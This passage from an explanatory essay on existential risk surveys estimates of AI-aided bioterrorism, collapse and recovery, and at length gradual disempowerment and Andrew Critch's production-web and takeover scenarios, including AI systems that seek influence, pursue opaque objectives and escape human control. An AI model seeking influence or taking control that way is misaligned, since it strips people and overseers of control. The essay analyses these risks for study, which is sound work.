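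Most of the experts expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. By the experts' own estimates, then, the risk was already 1.5% when the study came out.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives a second estimate, which covers only lone attackers. The annual chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI enabled an additional 10% of science graduates to make pathogens as complex as influenza and also helped them plan an attack. The expected result is 12,000 additional deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, or roughly one person in 6,000 worldwide. Using either forecast in P(doom) would require a further estimate of how often such an epidemic would kill thousands of times as many people.

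### Self-replicating machines and software

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler imagined molecule-sized machines that could copy themselves. He calculated that if each took 1,000 seconds to make a copy, their descendants would outweigh the Earth in less than two days, provided the raw materials lasted. People called the result "grey goo". Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the fear famous in 2000 with an essay in *Wired*. He worried more about engineered organisms, tiny machines and robots than about nuclear weapons, because all three might copy themselves and small groups might be able to make them. He proposed abandoning some lines of research.

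Drexler later revised his view. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing doesn't need free-roaming replicators. A tiny machine that is fixed inside a factory and depends on it for power and ingredients can't escape and spread through the environment. Somebody would have to design a runaway version on purpose, and Drexler and Phoenix thought more ordinary misuse, such as cheap new weapons, deserved more attention. The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas calculated in 2000 that replicators consuming the living world would give off a great deal of heat, which would limit how fast they could spread without being noticed.

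Drexler's reassurance that engineers can leave self-replication out of a nanofactory doesn't apply to mirror bacteria. A bacterium is already a free-living replicator, and a mirror version would copy a design that evolution has tested for billions of years.

Software can copy itself faster than anything biological. In January 2003, the number of computers infected by a worm called Slammer doubled about every 8.5 seconds, and within ten minutes it had infected most of the roughly 75,000 vulnerable machines. Its growth slowed partly because its own traffic clogged the network. It also infected only machines running particular Microsoft database software without a patch that had been available for six months. A worm harms people mainly by disrupting systems that run on computers, such as power and water, and engineers can rebuild those systems from clean copies. That makes software a more plausible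 cause of temporary collapse than of extinction, unless the software is a misaligned AI with its own plans, which belongs to the first pathway.

### Would a collapse be permanent?

Forecasters disagree enormously about how often a very bad pandemic would finish humanity off. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting competitions) and biological risk experts estimated the chance by 2100 of an engineered pathogen killing at least a tenth of humanity, and of one causing extinction, which the organisers defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives their median answers:

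| Group | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinctions per catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1 in 80 |
| Biological risk experts | 3% | 1% | 1 in 3 |

Dividing one median by another only roughly shows what any individual believed. The groups differ by a factor of about four on catastrophe and a hundred on extinction, so most of their disagreement is about whether a catastrophe would lead to extinction. New evidence may narrow such gaps. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters learned the results of a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work, and also saw one another's predictions. Their estimates of biological risk then moved noticeably closer.

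The main argument for a low extinction rate is that killing everyone is much harder than killing most people. If 99.99% of humanity died, about 800,000 people would remain. In 2020, the researcher Luisa Rodriguez examined a catastrophe of that size, with ruined infrastructure and a temporary change in climate, and still judged it fairly unlikely to cause extinction within about a generation. Survivors would inherit stored food, tools and farmland that had fed far more people. They would be scattered, so the species could survive even if one group died out.

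Isolation helps too. In the influenza pandemic of 1918, American Samoa kept ships out and recorded no deaths, while neighbouring Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its people. In 2020, Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson ranked island nations as refuges from an extreme pandemic and put Australia, New Zealand and Iceland at the top.

Mirror bacteria would remove much of this protection. A quarantine works because the disease eventually runs out of hosts elsewhere, but bacteria established in soil and water would still be there when the islanders opened their ports. Animals might carry them to the islands before then. The bacteria could also attack the crops and livestock that survivors needed. The severe mirror scenario is therefore one of the few biological disasters that could realistically cause extinction, though differences between hosts and between climates might leave some people alive.

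Even if some people survived, a collapse would be an existential catastrophe if they never rebuilt civilisation. There are decent reasons to expect them to rebuild. Farming arose independently in several parts of the world, and survivors would have libraries, scrap metal and improved crops that the first farmers lacked. Industrialisation is a weaker precedent because it began only once. The philosopher William MacAskill worries that a second attempt would be harder if people had already burned the easily reached coal.

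Failure to recover makes up a larger share of existential risk for people who think extinction is unlikely. Suppose survivors never rebuild after one in ten of the catastrophes that fall short of extinction. On the superforecasters' figures, that adds 0.079 percentage points to the 0.01% chance of extinction, so failed recovery makes up almost nine tenths of their existential risk from engineered pathogens. On the experts' figures, it adds 0.2 points to a 1% chance of extinction, so it makes up a sixth of the total.

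## The gradual disempowerment paper of 2025

The third pathway, gradual disempowerment, would be harder to notice than a collapse. Shops would stay open and parliaments would keep meeting while people slowly lost their say in what purposes these institutions serve. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this could happen even if AI systems did what their owners wanted, never conspired and never made a sudden leap in ability. They also published a peer-reviewed version at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

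"Gradual Disempowerment" starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want. One reason is that people deliberately steer these systems, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy. The other is that the systems can't run without people, so they have to keep them alive and reasonably willing to cooperate. The importance of this second reason is easy to overlook because it has applied to every society so far. Even regimes that seized property and committed genocide still needed human workers and soldiers, which gave people some leverage over them, and systems that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed.

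AI that can replace people would remove this dependence. It would also weaken deliberate steering, since a strike achieves little against an employer with no human staff.

### What happens when the economy, culture and the state need people less

Companies pay wages because they need labour, and wages turn workers into customers whose choices shape what companies make. If AI does the same work for less, companies that keep human staff lose business to those that automate. Wages then make up less of the economy, and more production goes to whoever still has money to spend, which may be other automated companies. Managers also hand decisions to AI, because waiting for human approval slows things down. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people get richer but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to get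 what they need.

Culture has always needed human minds to carry it. A belief that reliably killed everyone who held it would die out, much like a virus that kills its hosts too quickly. The history of ideologies shows that this is a weak safeguard, but it does set a limit. AI can now write the songs, choose who hears them and act as the friend who recommends them. David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist and co-author of the paper, expects machines to pass ideas among themselves as well. Part of culture could then spread without human carriers, and harm to people would no longer slow it down.

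States need taxes, officials and soldiers. Duvenaud thinks democracy spread mainly because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power built better armies and richer economies. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did the paperwork and the fighting, a government would lose much less by ignoring its citizens. Countries that live on oil money are a partial precedent, since many tax their citizens lightly and give them little say. Norway is an exception. It was already a democracy when it found oil, which suggests that good institutions can outlast the need for tax revenue, though Norway still needs its people for nearly everything else.

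When people lose influence over one system, their influence over the others becomes harder to defend. If voters ask for a law to protect human jobs, companies that profit from automation can spend some of those profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion. If the law fails, their profits grow, and so does their budget for the next campaign. The government also comes to depend more on these companies' taxes, so it has less reason to listen to people who have lost their wages, just as they turn to it for support. Kulveit and colleagues therefore don't expect strength in one system to make up for weakness in another.

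### A hundred firms

According to the paper, a coordination failure would keep people from simply stopping. Suppose, for example, that a hundred firms compete in one market. A firm that hands its decisions to AI gains 5, because it acts faster and pays fewer managers. But every firm, including that one, loses 0.1 from each handover. The loss might come from regulators who can no longer follow the market, or from a shrinking supply of people who know how to run a business without AI.

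If n firms have handed over, each of them gets 5 − 0.1n, and each of the others gets −0.1n:

| Firms that have handed over | Result for each of them | Result for each other firm | Total for all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.9 | −0.1 | −5 |
| 25 | 2.5 | −2.5 | −125 |
| 50 | 0 | −5 | −250 |
| 99 | −4.9 | −9.9 | −495 |
| 100 | −5 | – | −500 |

A firm that hands over gains 5 and creates a cost of 10, of which it bears 0.1 and the other 99 firms together bear 9.9. Each firm therefore does 4.9 better by handing over, whatever the others do. So all 100 firms hand over and each ends at −5, whereas each would have had 0 if none had handed over.

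The first handover already leaves the group 5 worse off. But the firms that move early stay in profit until half the market has followed, so handing over looks like a success for a long time. Foresight doesn't help, because the last holdout may understand exactly what has happened and still lose 9.9 by refusing, compared with only 5 by joining.

A partial agreement would help a little. If 60 firms held back, each would lose 4 instead of 5, and the 40 outsiders would each gain 1. But any member could still do 4.9 better by leaving the agreement. In a market of only 40 firms, there would be no trap, because the handover would leave each firm 1 better off. The example shows that such a trap can exist. Whether the real economy is in one depends on how much harm the lost influence does, which nobody knows.

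Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, analyse a similar trap in which the shared cost is lost customers. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, but the worker then has less to spend, and that hurts every firm in the industry. Let s be the saving per automated task, ℓ the spending that the industry loses, N the number of firms, and k a measure of how quickly automation gets harder as a firm does more of it. When the results lie between 0 and 1, the shares of tasks automated are:

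Each firm acting alone: (s − ℓ/N) / k

Best for all the firms together: (s − ℓ) / k

In one illustration, AI costs 30% of the wage, displaced workers recover 30% of their lost income, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products. Replacing a worker saves a firm 70% of the wage but reduces spending on the industry's products by 35% of the wage, so firms in a very competitive market automate twice as much as would be best for them. A monopolist would bear the whole loss, so it would automate only as much as was best for it.

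In this model, a tax on each automated task changes the incentive to automate, but a universal basic income or a tax on capital income does not. The same is true of the hundred firms. A 50% tax on profits, with losses deductible, would still leave each firm 2.45 better off for handing over, whereas a charge of 5 per handover would stop them all. However, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model lost sales, which could recover, and do not address lost control.

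### Experiments with groups of AI agents

Simulations with current AI systems offer some evidence about what happens when everyone has a loyal agent. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested 77 scenarios in four settings, giving simulated users with competing requests either one AI agent each or a single agent that served them all. The separate agents generally produced worse results for the group.

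In one setting, four to sixteen researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. A single agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could message one another and 7% when they couldn't. Larger teams often stalled. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

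In another setting, personal assistants placed a joint food order or booked a trip, and one user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. Someone had nearly always sent the request to the agent placing the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent ordered before the message appeared in the text it was working from.

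These results support the claim that loyal agents don't automatically produce a good result for the group, but they support the rest of the argument much less. Most of the failures were blunders, such as idle agents and unread messages, whereas the hundred firms end up at −5 without making any mistakes. The harm was a bad schedule or a wrong order, and nobody permanently lost influence. Simple rules also fixed much of the problem. In a simulated clinic, better instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. But somebody had to be able to give every agent the same instructions, and Paliskara and colleagues warn that real shared workspaces may have nobody in that role. The single agent is also a poor model for keeping people in charge, because it makes everyone's decisions.

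Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, found another way for similar agents to fail together. When agents choosing between two roads were given the same forecast of what others would do, they crowded onto one road, and the average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes. Any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching. When 15 agents shared the roads with 5 people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44. In this case, people who let an AI choose their route would do worse on average than those who chose for themselves, which is a reason to take decisions back. By contrast, the pressure in the firms example appears only once the agents are good enough that firms gain by handing decisions to them.

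*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) reports a third experiment, in which an AI assistant helps one person in simple simulated worlds while a bystander shares the space. When the assistant inferred its user's goal and pursued it, the bystander lost power in up to 96% of the worlds. When it tried to increase its user's options instead, the figure dropped to 27%. So an assistant can serve its user faithfully and still disempower someone else, though how often this happens depends a good deal on the goal its designers give it.

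### Earlier versions of the idea

Paul Christiano described a slow loss of control in the first part of his 2019 essay "What failure looks like". He argued that machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure, but not what they actually want. For example, training a system to reduce reported crimes is easier than training it to prevent crime, and training it to persuade people is easier than training it to help them work out what is true. In his scenario, people at first notice the gap and patch the measures. As more of the world runs on such systems, human reasoning loses influence, and the systems end up working against attempts at reform. The second part of the essay describes AI systems that seek influence and eventually take over, which is closer to Carlsmith's scenario.

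Christiano's slow failure depends on AI systems that pursue a poor substitute for what people want. Kulveit and colleagues think the danger would remain if each system served its owner perfectly, so their argument doesn't need that assumption. (Andrew Critch, the co-author of the taxonomy of omnicides, has defended a similar idea and thinks it likelier than a takeover.)

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts "decisive" risks, in which one large event causes the catastrophe, with "accumulative" ones. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms from AI, such as misinformation, surveillance and economic disruption, weaken society until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes a permanent collapse.

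People often mention Kasirzadeh's hypothesis alongside gradual disempowerment, but her scenario ends with a final shock that causes collapse. The scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe needs no such shock, and the economy may be booming when people lose control of it. If the final shock in Kasirzadeh's scenario were an engineered pandemic, someone who classified catastrophes by their immediate cause would count it as societal collapse from dangerous technology, while someone who asked why society was so fragile might count it as gradual disempowerment.

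### Duvenaud's 70% to 80%

In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025 for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Duvenaud put the probability of doom by 2100 at 70% to 80%. He defined doom as a world in which almost everything he values has been destroyed. People might not literally be dead in such a world, but might, for example, exist only as poor digital copies that nobody ever runs.

Duvenaud's total covers more than gradual disempowerment. Wiblin had asked how the risk divided between sudden and gradual disempowerment, and Duvenaud gave a single figure. He had already said that in the most likely future, gradual disempowerment progresses partway before alignment fails or a faster takeover happens. He had also worked on the more familiar kind of loss of control at Anthropic, and he thought that research was still massively underfunded.

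Duvenaud's P(doom) also depends heavily on what he values. He expects competition to replace humans with beings that are better at growing, and he counts that as doom even if the successors are fairly interesting. Wiblin asked what the figure would be if he counted a lively future full of such beings as good. Duvenaud said 5% or 10%, his estimate of the chance that one permanent ruling power takes over and gets values badly wrong. That change in values lowers his total by roughly a factor of ten without changing what he expects to happen.

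### Would property, votes or wealth protect people?

Wiblin pointed out that if people own the AI systems, the profits should go to people. Duvenaud replied that owning everything hasn't always been enough. The English aristocracy had the land and the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet it mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings who once held absolute power became figureheads. Duvenaud thinks a small population of "legacy humans" might legally own a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times larger than today's without understanding it or making any decisions in it. It isn't clear to him that such property rights would hold.

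The comparison with aristocrats and kings is weaker than it looks, because they lost ground to other people, who wanted power for themselves and could organise to get it. Machines that obeyed their owners wouldn't try to replace them, so the threat would have to come from other owners, from governments, or from AI systems that people had set up to act on their own. Duvenaud admitted that he had no decisive argument to rule out people keeping at least a small share of the income forever.

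People would still be able to vote, but Duvenaud expects politicians to promise to protect jobs and then find that they can't, because any country that slowed automation would fall behind. He also thinks that people who live on government payments would have the time and the motive to become full-time activists. If a third of the population could block roads all day, the government might decide that it could no longer allow protest. It would need security forces willing to enforce that policy, which is more plausible if they are machines.

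Rising wealth might make up for lost influence, at least for a while. If the economy grows a thousandfold while the share that goes to humans falls from all of it to 5%, people will be fifty times richer and can buy fifty times as much of anything whose price hasn't changed. But if machines have uses for land and its price rises in proportion to the economy, people can afford only a twentieth as much of it as before. Duvenaud expects a long and comfortable period that ends when some basic resource becomes scarce. The government might then see a family with an acre to itself as wasteful, because the same energy could run millions of digital minds. Wealth could therefore compensate people for as long as they could defend their claim to the resources they live on, which may be hard without influence.

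### Could people reverse it, and would it be a catastrophe?

Losing influence for fifty years would be bad, but it wouldn't count toward P(doom) if people could later get it back. Kulveit and colleagues describe the loss as permanent, but this is one of the less certain parts of their case. A firm that took its decisions back after every firm had handed theirs to AI would lose another 4.9, which is a reason to expect the loss of influence to last. But governments can change what every firm does at once, and a crisis sometimes makes them willing to.

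How much gradual disempowerment adds to P(doom) depends heavily on whether recovery gets harder with time. Suppose people have a 2% chance each year of taking back control. They would then have a 64% chance of succeeding within fifty years, and given long enough, success would be almost certain. If instead the yearly chance halves every decade, because fewer people remember how to run things and the machines become better at preventing interference, the chance that they ever succeed is only about a third. Someone who assigns a 30% probability to gradual loss of influence would add almost nothing to P(doom) under the first assumption and about 20 percentage points under the second.

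Some people deny that losing control would be so terrible. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes how humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems, but people in that situation wouldn't be disempowered in the sense that matters here. Cappelen and colleagues disagree with Carlsmith about a harder case, in which people are treated well but couldn't do anything about it if that stopped.

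Wiblin raised a philosophical version of the objection. If some things are valuable whatever people think of them, or if AI systems have experiences that matter, a future run by machines could be good even if no human endorsed it. Duvenaud answered that people who stayed in control could still choose such a future if they came to want it. This is a good reason to keep control while the question is open, but it doesn't show that every future without human control would be a catastrophe, so a P(doom) estimate should leave some room for futures that turn out well by luck.

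### Would people let it happen?

The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios treat people as onlookers. In his reading, Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh both include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it. He argues that societies interpret what is happening to them and organise in response. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s, and film and television writers went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI. The workers AI displaces are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organising.

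He also doubts that the process would look the same everywhere. The European Union has stronger labour protections than the United States, and China's government controls its companies much more tightly. He expects some places to hand over decisions quickly and others to resist. He proposes the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectations about advanced AI become strong enough to change how it develops. A widely believed warning about disempowerment could therefore prevent it.

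Jedlička is right that the paper says little about resistance. But his historical examples are less encouraging than he needs, because the British government sent soldiers against the machine-breakers and the machines stayed. Kulveit and colleagues would add that past rebels had leverage because the economy needed their work and the army needed men like them. Differences between countries help only if the cautious ones can keep up with the rest, or at least defend themselves. Jedlička accepts that some futures may still end in disempowerment, and that the process could run for a long time before unrest interrupts it.

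Resistance also wouldn't necessarily make people safer. Suppose someone assigns 24 percentage points of P(doom) to gradual disempowerment, then decides that half of those worlds would see a major revolt. If half of the revolts restored human influence, P(doom) would fall by 6 points. The 6 points for failed revolts would remain, though some might move to the societal collapse pathway if the fighting caused a permanent collapse.

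### Measuring human influence

Kulveit and colleagues suggest ways to measure whether human influence is declining. For the economy, they would track AI's share of output, as statisticians already track labour's share, along with how many major company decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. For culture, they would track the share of popular content that AI creates. For the state, they would look at whether laws have become too complicated for people to follow, how far courts and security services rely on AI, and whether elections still change policy.

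Some figures exist on who does the work. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that technology companies laid off over 100,000 workers in 2025 and that AI was named as a main cause in more than half of the cases. Paliskara and colleagues cite a projection that one Anthropic product, Claude Code, would write over a fifth of all public changes on the code-sharing site GitHub by the end of 2026. These figures don't measure influence, because a person can have complete influence over work that a machine does. The chief executive of the payments company Block, for example, kept his decision-making power after the company cut nearly half its staff in February 2026.

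The largest direct measurement concerns individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain, Douglas and Duvenaud (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that might lead users to believe false things, adopt value judgements that weren't their own, or act against their own values. Severe cases of the most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Some users had the chatbot write every message in a romance and appeared to send them unchanged. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

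In a separate set of conversations on which users had given feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, but the kind of user who leaves feedback may have changed. Users also gave the moderate and severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average. That fits the idea that people can like each step of a process that weakens them, but the study can't show whether voters have less influence on governments or customers on companies. It also mostly measured the potential for harm, because the researchers usually couldn't see what users did afterwards.

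Others want a single index. Duvenaud said in the 2025 interview that his co-author Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting site Metaculus, was helping to develop a Gradual Disempowerment Index. *Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes an index for culture, which is a weighted average of four scores: how much popular culture humans make, how much of its distribution they decide, how much they interact with one another rather than with AI, and how diverse AI-made culture is compared with human culture. Each country would choose its own weights, which could change its result considerably. A country with scores of 0.4, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.7 gets 0.50 with equal weights, but 0.26 with 70% of the weight on distribution and 10% on each of the others.

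### Remedies

Kulveit and colleagues propose measures to limit AI's influence. Governments could tax the revenue that AI generates and distribute the money to people, require human oversight of important decisions, and restrict AI systems from owning assets. People could also come to disapprove of institutions that leave too much to machines. They also propose strengthening human influence directly through faster and more representative democratic processes, better forecasting, and AI delegates that argue for a person's interests. It is unclear whether such delegates could solve the coordination failure itself. Kulveit and colleagues also call for research on "ecosystem alignment", which means keeping a whole society of people and machines responsive to human values.

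Oversight rules are perhaps the easiest of these measures to reduce to a formality. An official who must approve a thousand AI decisions a day, and who does worse than the AI whenever she overrules it, will probably end up approving everything. The tax could do more, depending on its design. If it only shares out the profits, it would keep people fed, but firms would have largely the same incentive to hand work over to AI, and people would depend more on the government that pays them.

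Duvenaud thinks people need to improve their institutions early, while others still have reason to listen to them. That would be worth doing anyway, but national institutions can't remove competition between countries. Like the 60 firms that held back, a group of governments that agreed to keep people in charge would be better off than if everyone had handed over control, but each would still have a reason to leave the agreement. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

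## Andrew Critch's estimate that slow loss of control is likelier than takeover

Andrew Critch, the Berkeley AI researcher who co-wrote the taxonomy of omnicides, has put separate numbers on a fast and a slow loss of control, and his number for the slow one is higher. In October 2024 he gave humanity about a 15% chance of surviving the development of AI. He divided the other 85% between two dangers:

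| Danger | Chance of extinction | When most of it becomes unavoidable | When the last people die in those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity loses control of one of the first AGI systems | 35% | By 2030 (28 points) | Before 2040 |
| Humanity avoids that, then gradually cedes the Earth to AGI | 50% | 2030 to 2040 (40 points) | 2040 to 2050 |

AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means roughly AI that can do all the work people do. Critch gave an 80% chance that it would arrive before the end of 2029. In a reply to a reader he gave the 40 points as 44, but 80% of 50 is 40, and his essay now says 40. The description of *Andrew Critch vs. Liron Shapira* (2024), a Doom Debates interview from the following month, repeats the 85% and gives the slow route as his most likely scenario.

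Critch told the same reader that he saw an 85% chance of everyone being dead by 2050. The dates in the table cover only 68 of those 85 points, so the scenarios behind the other 17 would also have to kill everyone by then. The first set of dates refers to when extinction becomes inevitable, which people might not notice, so a prosperous 2035 wouldn't show that he was wrong.

Critch's estimate covers only extinction, a narrower event than most estimates cover. Christiano's 46% and Duvenaud's 70% to 80% both include futures with survivors, yet Critch's number is higher than either. He thinks that people must keep some economic or political power over machines to stay alive, "almost by definition", so he considers a future in which they are powerless but comfortable unlikely. He also doesn't list terrorism or engineered pandemics separately.

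### Industrial dehumanization

Critch uses "machine economy" for the industries that machines need in order to exist and multiply, such as mining, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight. The "human economy" consists of industries that serve people but not machines, such as healthcare, farming, education and entertainment. The machine economy currently depends on people as workers and customers. In industrial dehumanization, the machine economy automates until it no longer needs people in either role. It can then grow without anyone being alive, and Critch expects pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or all three to kill everyone.

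Like Kulveit and colleagues, Critch attributes part of this to competition between firms. But he expects extinction because he thinks 1% to 10% of humanity will willingly tolerate the process and gain power from it, until machines replace them as well. He calls their attitude "successionism". Some successionists think humanity deserves to end because of what it has done to other species. Others regard AI systems as humanity's children, or are in love with one. Critch also includes people who pursue their own goals or next year's profits whatever happens afterwards, and compares them to tobacco and oil executives.

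Critch has talked with hundreds of colleagues in AI and believes that more than 1% of developers, perhaps as many as 10%, feel this way. This is one person's impression, and people risk nothing by telling a colleague that machines should inherit the Earth. The category also includes people who would behave very differently in a crisis. A shortsighted executive might support a ban once his own family was in danger, but a convinced successionist wouldn't. Critch doesn't say how many of each he expects, although the chance of stopping the process depends on it.

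Successionism is also why Critch doesn't think obedient AI would be enough. Humanity could die out even if the machines did exactly what their owners asked, because the owners might not much care whether it survives.

### The production web

Critch had described the process three years earlier in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a 2021 post that tells one story in several versions. Software companies sell a "management assistant" that recommends profitable decisions, and managers discover that it can manage the staff without them. Firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms in materials, construction and utilities trade increasingly with one another because they close deals faster. Together with robotic factories, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside, and the human workers leave with generous retirement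 packages.

People don't object at first, because the web sells them many cheap goods. The low prices also make it hard to bring an antitrust case, since American antitrust law is mainly concerned with harm to consumers. The firms stop using banks, which are too slow, and auditors can no longer trace their transactions. By the time everyone agrees that the firms no longer serve people, their facilities are well defended and supply people's basic needs. Farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen then dwindle until nobody can survive.

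In a second version, engineers automate their jobs before managers do. In a third, banks automate to keep up and regulators demand detailed reports, but the firms move to countries with looser rules. Those countries boom, and the strict ones relax their rules or lose influence. Every version ends the same way. Critch calls this kind of process a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that reaches its result whoever carries out each step. For example, a group walking to a restaurant gets there even if the person in front changes. If he is right, correcting a single firm or AI system would achieve little, and people would have to reduce the competitive pressure.

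The versions agree partly because Critch left competition unchecked in all of them while varying who automates first, so they illustrate the idea but don't test it. The process can also be fast. In a fourth version, automated trading organisations start covering the Earth with factories early in their second year. This danger differs from an ordinary takeover because many parties give up control through trade, whether quickly or slowly.

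One reader of the 2021 post pointed out that a firm run by aligned AI would also automate fully and join the web, and asked when it would start using its resources against its own shareholders. The question has no good answer in the original story because the firms there pursue opaque objectives left over from training, which makes it partly a story about misaligned AI. The 2024 account fits gradual disempowerment better, since its machines are obedient and the owners are indifferent.

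*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) retells the story with a less certain ending. In its best case, people shut the production web down and then endure decades of economic dislocation, possibly with famine. The paper compares the AI industry to the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now struggle to regulate, and to acacia trees, whose ants lose the ability to digest other food and so have to protect the tree.

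They also cite the 2010 "flash crash", when trading algorithms from many companies interacted in a way that wiped over $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. The crash is a good example of harm that nobody in particular caused, but also of people stepping in and reversing the damage. The disagreement over Critch's 50% is largely about whether people could still do that in 2035. Worlds where people shut the web down but suffer terrible harm in doing so belong in his 15%, since somebody survives.

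Critch and Tsimerman's 2025 taxonomy added a scenario in which people lose voting power as robots argue persuasively that they are sentient, win legal rights in one jurisdiction after another, and become a majority of the electorate. The taxonomy gives no probabilities, so it doesn't show whether Critch had changed his estimate.

### What 35% plus 50% implies

If a rogue AGI killed people by building a machine economy, Critch would count that only under the first danger, because people have no chance to prevent extinction once they have lost control. The second danger covers only worlds in which no such loss of control happens. The two pathways therefore don't overlap, so he can add their probabilities. He had implied this by calling the 50% "additional", and he explained the rule when a reader asked.

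The rule also makes it possible to work out a figure that Critch didn't state. Of every 100 worlds, 35 end in the first danger and 65 get past it. Of those 65, 50 die out anyway:

50 / 65 ≈ 77%

Even if people keep control of the first AGI systems, Critch thinks the chance of extinction is 77%, which makes it more than three times as likely as survival. Eliminating the risk of losing control of those first systems would therefore lower the total risk only from 85% to 77%, assuming the 77% stayed the same.

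| Change | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| Halve the first danger | 81% |
| Remove the first danger | 77% |
| Halve the later danger | 60% |
| Remove the later danger | 35% |

Lowering the later danger from 77% to about 64% would do as much good as eliminating the earlier one. This helps explain why Critch spent only a day or a day and a half a week on loss of control in 2024, even though he considers it the more imminent problem. He also gave it less time partly because many others were already working on it.

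Critch's ranking doesn't depend on which danger comes first. If the same two risks came in the opposite order, slow loss of control would account for 77 percentage points and takeover for 8.

The calculation depends on the 77% staying fixed. Critch thinks the best protection against the first danger is regulation that allows most uses of AI but strictly forbids fully automated AI research. Governments that could enforce such a rule might also be able to restrain automated industry, and the total would then fall by more than 8 points. A purely technical method of making AI obedient would do less to reduce the later danger, and might increase it by making automation more attractive.

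The 77% estimate is very high. For extinction to follow, the machine economy must become self-sufficient, people must fail to stop it, and everyone must then die by 2050. To give a combined probability of 77%, those three steps must average about 92% each. Critch supports his forecasts with years of research and over a decade of private forecasting practice, but he doesn't show how he arrived at this one.

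The last step seems the weakest. Greenblatt argued that even AI systems that had seized control might spare people, because doing so would require so little of them. In much of Critch's slow scenario, the machines obey humans, and most humans want to live, so reserving some land and clean air for people ought to be easier than after a takeover. Someone convinced by the rest of the story might still move many of the 50 points from extinction to permanent disempowerment. Their P(doom) would stay the same, but their estimate of the chance that everyone dies would fall greatly.

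### Would something faster happen first?

A reader of the 2024 essay doubted that industrial dehumanization would have time to kill anyone. The reader argued that technology advanced enough to run an economy without people would also make it easy to destroy them, so if AI stayed under control, somebody would probably use it to kill everyone fairly quickly, deliberately or by accident. Critch agreed that an extinction completed by 2035 would most likely come from loss of control, but his slow scenario continues until 2050.

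That deals with the timing but not with the rest of the objection. If a self-sufficient machine economy takes ten years to use up what people need, anyone who wants to misuse very powerful technology has access to it for those ten years. Suppose that in 20 of the 50 points Critch gives to slow loss of control, a weapon kills everyone before pollution or hunger can. His total would still be 85%, but his ranking would change, because those 20 points would move to dangerous technology and leave slow loss of control at 30, below takeover.

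Another reader argued that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose human extinction. In that case, the obstacle to preventing it is disagreement about whether it is coming and which policies would work. AI could help people work out both, and a slow process would give them years to use that help. This is probably the best reason to think 77% is too high.

Part of the answer, in Critch's essay, is that the people who accept replacement grow more powerful as the process continues. Suppose they own 5% of the world's capital and it grows by 30% a year because they automate without restraint, while everyone else's grows by 5%. After 14 years they would own about half. But the majority starts with 95%, and it can tax or forbid such growth if it recognises the danger early enough. Better shared knowledge would therefore help most in the first few years.

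Readers also disagreed about the 35%. One agreed with Critch that near-term loss of control was no greater a danger than the slow kind, because runaway AI self-improvement would be fairly easy to prevent if people were frightened enough. Another replied that people wouldn't be frightened enough, because the heads of the major AI companies were excited about self-improvement and were automating their own research as fast as they could. Christiano's worry in September 2026 that AI might soon automate AI research supports the second reader. If the near-term risk were 60% instead of 35% and the later risk stayed at 77%, slow loss of control would contribute only 31 percentage points.

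### Healthcare as a defence

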